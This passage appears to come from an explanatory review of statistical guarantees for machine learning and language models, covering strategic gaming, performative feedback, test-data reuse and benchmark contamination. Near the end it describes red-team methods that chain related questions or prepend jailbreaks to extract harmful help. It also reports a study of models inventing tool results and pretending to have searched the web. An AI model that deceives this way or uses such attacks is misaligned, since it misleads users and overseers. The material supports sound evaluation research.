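A valid 4 percent bound based on past loans no longer holds in the second row. The bank can restore the old default rate by moving the cutoff to 649, but then applicants who already deserved a loan have to spend up to $490 to get one. The bank also has to know how much applicants spend to raise their scores. If a point actually costs $20, applicants between 600 and 624 can't afford to reach 649, and the bank turns away people it wanted to lend to.

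With one score, the best cutoff is easy to find. With many features, Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal methods for cost functions that roughly separate into one term for the user's old position and one for the new. For general cost functions, they proved that even approximating the best rule is computationally hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a hardness result even for rules that are only locally optimal. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when users gamed the system only a little and the cost model was substantially wrong.

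### When predictions change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) treats strategic classification as a special case of a broader problem, in which deploying a model can change the data distribution. The paper writes D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. A certificate based on data collected under an old model θ₀ covers D(θ₀), so it may not hold for the new model's users, who come from D(θ).

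A bank that predicts a high default rate, for example, may charge higher interest, which causes more defaults. Suppose that when the bank predicts a rate of θ, the actual rate is

4% + 0.5θ.

A prediction of 4 percent leads to a rate of 6 percent. The bank retrains, predicts 6 percent and observes 7 percent. The next rate is 7.5 percent, and the sequence approaches 8 percent, where the prediction matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable because it has the lowest loss on the distribution it causes, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

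Repeated retraining doesn't always settle on one model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the field, describes hospitals that predict which patients will have to return and give those patients extra care. Suppose patients always return without this care and never return with it, and the hospital provides it when the predicted risk is at least 50 percent. A prediction of 100 percent makes the true risk zero. Retraining then gives a prediction of zero, the hospital withdraws the care, and the risk goes back to 100 percent. Perdomo and colleagues use a mathematically identical example to show that a stable point may not exist.

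"Performative Prediction" proves that retraining converges to a single stable point if the distribution's sensitivity to the model is less than γ/β, where γ is the minimum curvature of the loss and β limits how fast the loss's gradient changes with the model or the data. The bank's case meets this condition with squared error as the loss, because the sensitivity is the slope of 0.5 and γ/β is 1.

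A stable model can still be a bad one. The bank's 8 percent prediction is accurate, but the prediction causes half of those defaults. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model has the highest loss of any model when each is evaluated on the distribution it causes.

### How much feedback can a guarantee survive?

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask when conformal prediction can guarantee coverage at a stable point. They measure feedback by a number L such that, for any two models f and g,

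TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L · d(f, g),

where TV is the total variation distance and d is a chosen distance between models. In the bank example, d is the difference between two predictions and L is 0.5. Coverage is a probability, so it can differ between the two distributions by at most this amount.

If L is less than 1, the developer can retrain until the model is close to stable, deploy it, and calibrate it on fresh data. If the model is within distance r of the stable one, coverage at the stable point is at least

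1 − α − L·r.

With α = 10 percent, L = 0.5 and r = 0.02, coverage is at least 89 percent.

The amount of data required grows on the order of 1/(1 − L)². In the bank example, if the actual default rate is a + Lθ, the stable rate is a/(1 − L), so an error of 0.1 percentage points in a becomes 0.2 points at L = 0.5 and 1 point at L = 0.9. Keeping the error in the stable rate at 0.1 points therefore requires estimating a 2 or 10 times as precisely. Because precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, this takes about 4 times as much data at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method can avoid this growth in general, and that their method matches it up to logarithmic factors when the loss is smooth and sufficiently curved. Without those conditions, their method can need up to 1/(1 − L)³ times as much data, which is 1,000 times at L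 = 0.9.

In a simulation with L between 0 and 0.7, keeping coverage within 2 percentage points of the target required about 107/(1 − L)² + 97 cases, or roughly 200 at L = 0 and 525 at L = 0.5. The increase is less than fourfold because the constant 97 doesn't depend on feedback.

When L is at least 1, no method with a finite sample can guarantee both coverage and useful prediction sets at the stable point in every environment. The proof uses two nearly identical environments. In one, the default rate is always slightly above the bank's prediction, say by 0.01 percentage points, until the rate reaches 99.99 percent. In the other, it is slightly below the prediction until it reaches 0.01 percent. The bank can't reliably distinguish the two from a sample of 1,000 loans, but repeated retraining leads to nearly everyone defaulting in the first and nearly everyone repaying in the second. The only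 useful prediction set is "default" in the first environment and "repay" in the second. If the bank doesn't know which environment it is in, it must either risk being wrong or use a set that contains both outcomes and is therefore uninformative.

This result is narrow. A bank that started at 50 percent would need 4,999 rounds of retraining to reach either extreme. At one round a month, that would take more than 400 years, and the bank would notice the drift long before then. The theorem also applies only to coverage at the stable point. A developer who freezes a model and calibrates it on fresh cases from the model's own users gets ordinary conformal coverage for those users, whatever L is, provided the distribution does not change afterward.

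The threshold of 1 also depends on how one measures the distance between models. In the proof, the model is a predicted probability, so predictions and outcomes share a scale, but a credit cutoff has no natural scale. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's lending model, L is the effect of a loan on the chance of default, multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any score. If a loan changes that chance by 10 percentage points and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, L is 0.1. Rescaling the same applicants' scores to run from 0 to 100 reduces L to 0.001.

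Their lending experiment combines real records from a public credit dataset with simulated manipulation. When conformal prediction was calibrated on old, unmanipulated records, coverage fell well below the 90 percent target as manipulation grew stronger. Retraining the model and recalibrating on fresh data kept coverage close to the target by widening the intervals. The comparison doesn't show how much the retraining contributed, since recalibrating on fresh data should restore coverage even if the model is frozen.

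### Preparing for the worst response

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, model people's responses before deployment instead of waiting for retraining to settle. For each calibration case, they consider the changes a person might make with any amount of effort from none to a plausible maximum. They record the worst conformal score across those changes, then use these worst scores to set the threshold in the usual way. A new case's worst score is exchangeable with the calibration cases' worst scores, so the ordinary proof applies. With probability at least 1 − α, the prediction set contains the right answer under every modeled change.

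The method assumes that altering the input does not change the right answer. This assumption is reasonable for spam, which is still spam after the sender rewords it, but it fails when a loan itself changes the chance of default. The table shows results for simulated responses with a 90 percent target. The "adapted" models had been retrained repeatedly on altered inputs.

| Task | Model | Coverage, standard method | Coverage, strategic method | Extra labels per set |
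|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting student dropout | Ordinary | 57% | 90% | 1.08 |
| Predicting student dropout | Adapted | 76% | 91% | 0.52 |
| Detecting spam | Ordinary | 15% | 91% | 1.06 |
| Detecting spam | Adapted | 40% | 90% | 0.38 |

An email has only two possible labels, so a set with one extra label carries little information, and the adapted model makes a large practical difference. The guarantee also depends on the modeled effort: coverage held when simulated people made less effort than expected but generally failed when they made more, unless the calibration had already allowed for a lot of effort.

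As Mahrous and Di Pietro argue, these sets can be needlessly wide if the population settles on a milder response than the worst one modeled. But the strategic method is more useful to a service that can't wait for responses to settle or expects them to keep changing.

### Could anyone measure L for a chatbot?

A developer could partly estimate L by randomly assigning users to two versions of a chatbot, as Jahani and colleagues did with image generators, and comparing their prompts. If 30 percent of the new version's prompts and 20 percent of the old version's concern medicine, the total variation distance between the two prompt distributions is at least 10 percentage points. Every such comparison gives only a lower bound, because the distance is the largest difference over all possible events. A guarantee needs an upper bound on L that holds for every pair of models, including ones nobody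 has built. The developer would also need a meaningful measure of distance between language models, and it isn't clear what that would be.

Randomly assigning individual users to versions also misses some effects. Users of different versions exchange tips, and habits can take months to form, but Jahani and colleagues' sessions lasted at most 25 minutes.

Logs from deployed systems cover longer periods but mix the effects of many causes. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They used proxies for the distance between distributions because nobody knows the true distribution of text. On one measure, where lower values mean a larger difference, prompts from different periods averaged 0.54 and prompts from different places 0.05. They also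 trained small models on one set of prompts, and these lost an average of 73 percent of comparisons with models trained on prompts from the new setting. New users, outside events and changes in the chatbot could all have contributed to the shift over time, so these figures don't give an estimate of L.

Narrower effects are easier to measure. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier study of search advertising, which found that moving an ad from the second position to the first increased clicks per impression by 0.0048, or 21 percent. A developer could likewise randomly assign users to two versions of a chatbot and compare their failure rates without estimating L.

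### Partial remedies

Modeling how users respond to the system works best when they have a clear goal and predictable costs, as loan applicants do. For open-ended conversation, Csillag and colleagues suggest simulating users with language models, but the guarantee would then cover only the simulated behavior.

Giving users less feedback makes a rule harder to learn. But Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy fragile, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) identifies another problem: when people can't see the rule, the designer no longer knows how they will respond to it. Limiting the number of attempts helps against random search. If the failure probability p is one in a million, 100 random tries have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a failure. Such limits help much less against someone who has many accounts or a better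 way to search.

A developer can also weaken the feedback, as Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend when L is at least 1. If the bank's slope were 0.9, the stable default rate would be 40 percent. Making interest rates respond half as strongly to predictions would cut the slope to 0.45 and the stable rate to 7.3 percent.

For ordinary users, the most dependable remedy is probably to test or recalibrate after each release, starting with a small share of users chosen at random. Each release needs more trials if the bounds for many releases must all hold. To have 95 percent confidence in all the bounds for 20 releases, a developer can give each one a δ of 0.25 percent. Showing that the failure probability is below 0.1 percent then takes about 5,990 trials without a failure per release, compared with 2,995 for one release at 95 percent confidence. Recalibration can also cause a new shift. *Distributed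 Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that updating safety margins changes how the system acts, which can change the distribution of scores and invalidate the guarantee.

Some guarantees, such as that of adaptive conformal inference, hold for any sequence of inputs, including one chosen by an attacker. But they limit only the share of errors over time. An attacker could make the system fail on one important question for every nine trivial ones it gets right, and the system would still meet a 10 percent error target.

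## What happens when the same test data are used again and again?

Developers adapt to tests, much as users adapt to systems, by looking at the results, changing the model and running the same test again. This can make a bound false even if the users and their questions stay the same.

The rule of three and the Clopper-Pearson formula assume that the model does not depend on the test cases, but a developer who has seen the results can pick a model for which the test was unusually easy.

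### The best of a hundred models

Suppose 100 models each have a true failure probability of 1 percent. A developer gives them all the same 3,000 questions and releases the one with the fewest failures. Each model fails 30 questions on average, but if the models' failures are independent of one another, the released model typically fails only about 17. For 17 failures, the Clopper-Pearson formula gives a 95 percent upper bound of 0.85 percent, which is below the true 1 percent. The released model's bound would be too low in about 97 percent of such selections.

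Dividing δ by 100, as the union bound requires, raises the winner's bound to 1.2 percent, which holds. The correction is small because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, like the description-length penalty for bounds from training data. Versions of one model usually share many failures, so the winner's advantage is often smaller in practice, but the corrected bound is valid whether or not they do.

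### Why adaptive choices cost more

This correction works only if the developer could have listed all the models before seeing any results. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, gives an example of what can happen otherwise. Take 3,000 yes-or-no questions whose right answers are coin flips, and test many models that guess at random. The developer keeps the ones that score above 50 percent and builds a new model from their majority vote. Every model's true accuracy is 50 percent, but the average scores on this test are higher:

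| Random models tested | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.3% | 54% |
| 300 | 52.6% | 57% |
| 3,000 | 53.2% | 71% |

For a fixed list of 3,000 models, the union bound allows for a gain of 4.3 points by luck, while the vote gains 21 points. The vote was not on the list, because the test results determined which models took part in it. A list written in advance would have to include all 2³⁰⁰⁰ possible votes. The error therefore grows roughly like √(k/n) for k adaptive questions about n cases, compared with √(ln k / n) for questions fixed in advance.

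Test data can give a misleading answer to even the second question. Smith points out that the last digits of a very precise first answer can encode the whole test set. The second question can then be about a property that every test case has and almost nothing else has.

### A holdout set that developers can reuse

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout that controls what developers learn from a held-out test, or holdout set. It works as follows:

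1. The developer submits a model, and the algorithm computes its failure rate on the training data and on the holdout set.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, the algorithm returns the training rate. The developer learns only that the two are close.
3. Otherwise, the algorithm returns the holdout rate plus random noise and subtracts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

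The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so that replacing one case barely changes the probability of any answer. This property, called differential privacy, was originally meant to protect people whose records are in a database. Here it prevents developers from learning enough about particular cases to tailor a model to them, however they use the answers.

In a simulation, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 random attributes that had no relation to the labels. An analyst built a classifier from the 500 that looked most predictive on both the training and the holdout data. Its accuracy on the ordinary holdout set was over 63 percent, although its true accuracy was 50 percent. Thresholdout's estimate was within about 4 points of the true accuracy.

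Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, worked out how many questions one can answer from n cases to within an error of α when the answers include noise. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Questions and answers | Number of questions | With n = 100,000 and α = 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, exact averages | α²n | 250 |
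| Adaptive, averages with noise | α⁴n² | 62,500 |
| Fixed in advance, exact averages | Exponential in α²n | Over 10¹⁰⁰ |

The missing constants can be large. For 100 adaptive questions, at most 10 of which reveal overfitting, Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 55 million holdout cases to keep the error within 5 points with 95 percent confidence. Using 1,660 fresh cases for each question would meet the same requirement with only 166,000 in total. Their simulation worked with 10,000 holdout cases because it used less noise than the proof requires, so it is evidence that the method helps but carries no guarantee.

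In general, no efficient algorithm can do much better than adding noise to the answers. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient algorithm can give valid answers to about n³ adaptive questions, where n is the number of cases in the data. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to about n², close to the number that adding noise can handle. Both proofs assume, as cryptographers do, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) shows that an algorithm with unlimited computing time can sometimes answer nearly exponentially many questions. This is not possible when each case has about n² attributes.

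The analyst in Steinke and Ullman's proof already knows the true distribution and asks questions designed to reconstruct the test set. Ordinary developers do neither, so these results don't show how quickly ordinary reuse makes a test unreliable.

### The Ladder

A competition leaderboard can reveal even less, because it only has to show each participant's best result so far. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) suggest publishing a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the old score. They also suggest rounding each published score to a multiple of that margin.

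With a margin of 1 percentage point, a score can improve at most about 100 times, however many models the participant submits. The possible histories are therefore few enough for a union bound to cover every model that could arise. For k submissions, the error is at most on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it grows much more slowly with k than the √(k/n) error of an ordinary leaderboard.

Blum and Hardt tried the majority-vote trick on a simulated competition with 4,000 hidden labels. The ordinary leaderboard greatly overstated the final model's accuracy, while the Ladder's error was no larger than one would expect from the best of a fixed list. The proof does not cover the version they used, which sets the margin with a significance test. The protection also weakens if participants open extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases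 needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard because little overfitting had occurred. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who only check whether a new model clearly beats the last one are unknowingly following the Ladder.

### Ten years of reuse in image recognition

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether reuse had done much harm. Researchers had been tuning models on two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues built new test sets of 2,000 and 10,000 images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed:

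| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy (rank) | New accuracy (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% (1) | 95.5% (1) |
| CIFAR-10, a basic ResNet | 93.5% (23) | 85.2% (24) |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% (31) | 73.1% (31) |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% (1) | 72.2% (3) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% (21) | 67.0% (21) |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% (64) | 44.0% (64) |

Each point gained on the original test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, so the drops shrank as models improved. If reuse had caused the drops, later models should have lost more accuracy, because their developers had more results to learn from. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drops to a small difference between the original and new images. When they kept only the new images that human annotators had most often matched to the label, the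 average ImageNet accuracy was 2 points above the original instead of 12 below.

This is good evidence against the worst kind of overfitting, though Recht and colleagues could not rule out that reuse had lowered every model's new score by about the same amount. It is also more reassuring about how models rank than about certificates of their accuracy. The best ImageNet model's original 95 percent confidence interval for accuracy was 82.5 to 83.2 percent, about 10 points above its accuracy on new images from the same source.

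### Leaked questions and selected scores

Test questions can end up in a language model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways this can happen: copies of benchmark files, web pages that discuss the questions, training sets of similar questions and answers, and deliberate inclusion. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites one study that found contamination of up to 91.8 percent and another that found it increasing over time. Deleting exact copies is not enough, according to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), because paraphrases and fragments of solutions can still point to the right answer.

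Correcting for the number of models tested can't fix the problem of leaked test questions. Suppose an assistant fails on 1 percent of new questions, but half of a 3,000-question test has leaked and the assistant has learned safe answers to that half. It will fail about 15 questions, which gives an upper bound of 0.77 percent, below the true failure rate. A larger test with the same share of leaked questions would push the bound even further below the true rate.

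Public leaderboards can avoid leaks by using new questions, but developers can still choose which scores to publish. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants there before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck could affect a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

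The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of the paper and 50 points for 20 variants in another. The operators, now called Arena, object that these figures depend on an arbitrary choice of variance. Their own simulation gives about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. They also argue, in *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the paper's simulation mixes luck with the legitimate benefit of finding a better model.

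The operators seem right about this distinction, but 11 points may be too low for models with fewer votes. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points above their average.

Fresh votes remove the luck in a score if the site discards the earlier votes. If it pools 3,000 new votes with 3,000 old ones, about half the luck remains. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows providers to test several private variants, but labels a released model's score preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes.

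The tested model must also be the released one. The Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was a version customized to appeal to voters, according to a statement from the leaderboard's operators quoted in Willison (2025).

### Retraining until a safety test passes

Reuse is especially risky in safety testing, because developers want to fix every failure they find. Suppose an assistant fails on 0.2 percent of questions, or about six in a test of 3,000. The developer trains it to answer those six correctly and reruns the test. The assistant now passes every question, so the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 0.10 percent on the failure rate. But the true rate is still almost 0.2 percent if the six failures had separate causes. If they shared one cause, the training may have fixed many other cases too. Rerunning the test can't show which happened, because the six failed questions have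 become training data.

The same thing can happen slowly across a whole field. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that when many developers try to improve on one benchmark, they select techniques that suit it. The paper recommends holding back some questions.

Dwork and colleagues' second algorithm, SparseValidate, suggests a way to reuse a safety test efficiently. An independent tester keeps the questions secret and reports only "pass" or "fail", and the developer stops at the first pass. Every earlier report is therefore a fail, so the developer cannot use the reports to tailor a version to these particular questions. The twentieth version, for example, is the one the developer would submit after any 19 fails, so the developer could have listed it in advance.

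The ordinary union bound therefore applies. As with 20 releases, each of 20 attempts to certify a 0.1 percent limit requires 5,990 questions without a failure, but here all the attempts can share one secret set. Using new questions for each attempt would take about 120,000 in total. But with a shared secret set, the developer has to use other data to find and study failures.

### Watching the results as they arrive

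A tester may also look at results during a test and decide whether to continue. With ordinary bounds, this raises the chance of error. Suppose the true failure probability is 0.1 percent. A tester who plans 2,995 trials has a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures and wrongly certifying that the rate is lower. If the tester is also willing to extend the test after a single failure to 4,742 trials, the length at which one failure is normally acceptable, the total chance of a wrong certificate rises to 7.6 percent.

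Anytime-valid methods avoid this problem. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) describe these methods as bets against a hypothesis. An e-value is a nonnegative number, computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. It can be read as the money held by a bettor who started with $1 in a game that is fair or unfavorable under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor's chance of ever reaching c dollars is at most 1/c. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) sets out this result, which is called Ville's inequality.

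To show that a failure probability is below 0.1 percent, a tester can start with $1 and bet that the probability is 0.02 percent. Each pass multiplies the money by 0.9998/0.999, or about 1.0008, and each failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.1, or 0.2. If the true probability is 0.1 percent, the average multiplier is 1, and if it is higher, the average is below 1. The tester can check after every case, stop once the money reaches $20, and claim with 95 percent confidence that the probability is below 0.1 percent. If no case fails, this takes 3,743 passes, compared with 2,995 in a test of fixed length. If one case fails, the tester can continue and needs 5,753 passes in all.

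*E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains that each bet has to be fair given everything that has already happened. Old questions can't be used for new bets, because the bettor may already know how the model answers them. After retraining, the bettor has to start again with $1, since money won on the old version is not evidence about the new one. If the developer may try 20 versions, the target rises from $20 to $400, and reaching it takes 7,485 passes without a failure. If questions leaked or the harm judge overlooks failures, the bettor can win money on an unsafe model no matter when the test stops.

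## Which distribution should a guarantee for a general-purpose model refer to?

The natural reference distribution for a program that detects pneumonia is the X-rays a hospital takes, but a general-purpose language model has no natural reference distribution. The same model may answer medical questions for one company and write software for another, and when it works as an agent, it also reads web pages and files that its user has never seen.

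A general-purpose model's failure probability depends on the mix of uses it is put to. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which scored 90.9 percent on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2 percent on another. If 90 percent of a user's questions resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, the expected score is 87.3 percent. With the proportions reversed, it is 58.8 percent.

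### Two answers from engineering

Software engineers use an operational profile, which *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) defines as a quantitative description of how people will use a system. In practice, it lists the system's operations and the probability of each. In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, published by StickyMinds, Musa describes a call-forwarding service based on an AT&T project. Processing fax calls made up 17 percent of the profile, so testers gave it 85 of their 500 test cases.

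The profile matters because users trigger some faults far more often than others. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

Musa considered the probabilities in a profile fairly easy to find, since earlier releases and business plans usually contain them. That is plausible for a telephone service with a short list of operations, but a general-purpose model has no such list. According to Zhao, its profile would have to cover users' aims, languages, expertise and earlier messages, all of which change over time. The profile also needs the frequency of each way of asking, because in one experiment that Zhao cites, changing a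 prompt's format without changing its meaning moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

Zhao proposes narrower claims, each about one service, one group of users and one kind of task. For example, a company might accept a customer-support model only if the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of serious failures in billing-dispute conversations is below 2.5 percent. That requires 119 conversations without a serious failure, by the zero-failure formula.

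Even a narrow profile is uncertain when the usage log is short. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) therefore estimates a range for each kind of use, with a method called the imprecise Dirichlet model. If m of M logged requests are of one kind, its share is between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s),

where s is the weight given to prior beliefs. With 5 medical questions among 98 requests and s = 2, the share is between 5 and 7 percent. The range narrows as the log grows, but it does not allow for future users who differ from past ones. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) had no usage data and weighted four benchmarks by their size instead. That makes the method easy to compare with others, but a benchmark's size reflects how many questions its developers wrote, not how often anyone asks them.

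Engineers of self-driving cars start from an operational design domain, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines as the conditions an automated driving system is designed for, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), an international standard, distinguishes this from the target operational domain, the conditions in which people expect the car to operate. According to the standard, no practical definition covers everything that can happen on the road. The boundary must therefore be objective, and the car needs a fallback maneuver for when it crosses it.

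A design domain specifies conditions but not their frequencies, so it can include rain without specifying how often it rains. A high-probability guarantee needs the frequencies too. The boundary of the domain is also harder to detect for language models. A rain gauge can show when rainfall exceeds a limit, but no instrument shows when a question about diet becomes a medical one, and a user can move from one to the other in a single message. The standard treats the domain of a fully automated car as unlimited, and a general-purpose model is more like that car than a shuttle bus on a fixed route.

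### What would each guarantee mean?

Testers can choose from at least four kinds of reference distribution. One comes from a red team, a group of people or programs that try to make the system fail.

| Reference distribution | What a 0.1 percent limit would mean | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Past traffic | The new model would fail on at most 1 in 1,000 of the messages that earlier users sent | Future users may ask for different things |
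| Public chat logs | The same, for people who agreed to share their conversations | The logs are older and leave out many kinds of use |
| Prompts from rules that testers write | The model fails on at most 1 in 1,000 of the prompts that the rules produce | The testers choose the frequencies |
| Attacks by a red team | At most 1 in 1,000 attacks by this team succeeds, given its methods and budget | Another team may be better |

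Zhao compares the two main purposes of testing to driving practice and a driving exam. An instructor repeats difficult maneuvers to find a learner's weaknesses, while an examiner wants to know how the learner would do on ordinary roads. Red teams are good at finding weaknesses, but their success rate does not show how often ordinary users will encounter a failure.

A bound on a red team's success rate also requires independent attacks. A human team that finds a trick will use it again, so its later attempts depend on its earlier ones. An automated attacker can avoid this by starting each conversation with no memory of the others. It can still adapt within a conversation, because the whole conversation counts as one case.

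### Distributions that testers write

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, use distributions of this kind in a method called C3LLM. They started from 68 harmful requests about cybercrime or about chemical and biological harm. For each request, the method works as follows:

1. Language models write questions that are related to the request but less harmful, and the testers keep 100 of them.
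2. A program links any two questions that are similar in meaning but not nearly identical. The questions and links form a graph.
3. The program draws a conversation by walking at random from one question to a linked one, without repeating any.
4. The tested model answers the questions in order, and GPT-4o judges whether any answer gives away what the harmful request asked for.

Fifty such conversations give a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability that a conversation is harmful. Wang and colleagues also tried other distributions. One picks questions at random and puts a jailbreak (a text meant to disable a model's safety training) before each with a probability of 20 percent. Another is adaptive, so the next question tends to be closer to the harmful request after the model answers and further from it after the model refuses. The table gives median 95 percent intervals over the 40 cybercrime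 requests.

| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Random walk | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 40–69% | 57–83% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 23–51% | 32–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% |
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–7% |

The highest lower bound, 72 percent for DeepSeek-R1, comes from random questions with jailbreaks. The highest from the random walk is 54 percent, in a version that always ends near the harmful request. Replacing the random questions with the adaptive attacker lowered DeepSeek-R1's bound from 72 to 54 percent but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 3 to 20 percent. Wang and colleagues found that the jailbreaks had little effect on the safer models, while sequences of related questions often worked better on them.

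Fifty conversations are enough to show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because the interval extends to 7 percent even if none of them is harmful. The program picks each question with equal probability, regardless of how likely people are to ask it, so a bound of 72 percent does not mean that 72 percent of real conversations about cybercrime would be harmful. RARETRAP is an extreme case of the same problem because its prompts come from random numbers.

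Lumos, the specification language from Chaudhary and colleagues, lets testers write such distributions as short programs. Each run of a program builds a new prompt from a random part of a graph, so the cases are i.i.d. by construction. Chaudhary and colleagues reproduced C3LLM's random walk in Lumos, then wrote new tests for models that interpret images from a simulated car.

In one of these tests, the model Qwen2-VL had to say whether a right turn was possible. The 95 percent interval for its rate of correct answers was 78 to 88 percent in clear weather but 3 to 10 percent in heavy rain. Chaudhary and colleagues call this a critical safety failure, but the test scored only whether answers were correct, not whether they were harmful. The turn was always possible, so the model erred by being too cautious. A more worrying error came in a braking test, where another model, Llava, saw a barrier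 ahead and answered that the road was clear.

Outsiders can read a written distribution, draw new cases from it and argue about its frequencies, none of which they can do with a company's private traffic.

### Replaying past traffic

OpenAI has tested how well past traffic predicts a new model's behavior. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 paper, describe a method with five steps:

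1. Draw random user messages from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Have another model count the known kinds, and use their rates as forecasts.
5. After release, repeat the same count on real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so even this reference distribution covers only part of ChatGPT's use.

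The main test was a forecast of 20 kinds of misbehavior for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues registered it before the model's release in March 2026. They revised it in April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The table shows some of the results, as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
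| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts the model's own reasoning doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Over three launches, there were 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 percent), while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. If these were independent trials, the 95 percent lower bound on replay's accuracy would be 68 percent. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one launch for which the team made a forecast before seeing the outcomes, and replay got all four right.

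Over all 20 categories, however, replay was no better than assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Replay had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories that changed a lot, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed little. A developer can't use replay for the first group and the old rates for the second, because nobody knows before release which categories will change a lot.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast rate was 21 times too low. That forecast corresponds to about three cases in 200,000 replayed conversations, for which the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is 3.9 per 100,000. The actual rate was nine times that bound. Replaying more conversations would have tightened the bound, but the actual rate would still have exceeded it, because the sample came from the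 wrong distribution.

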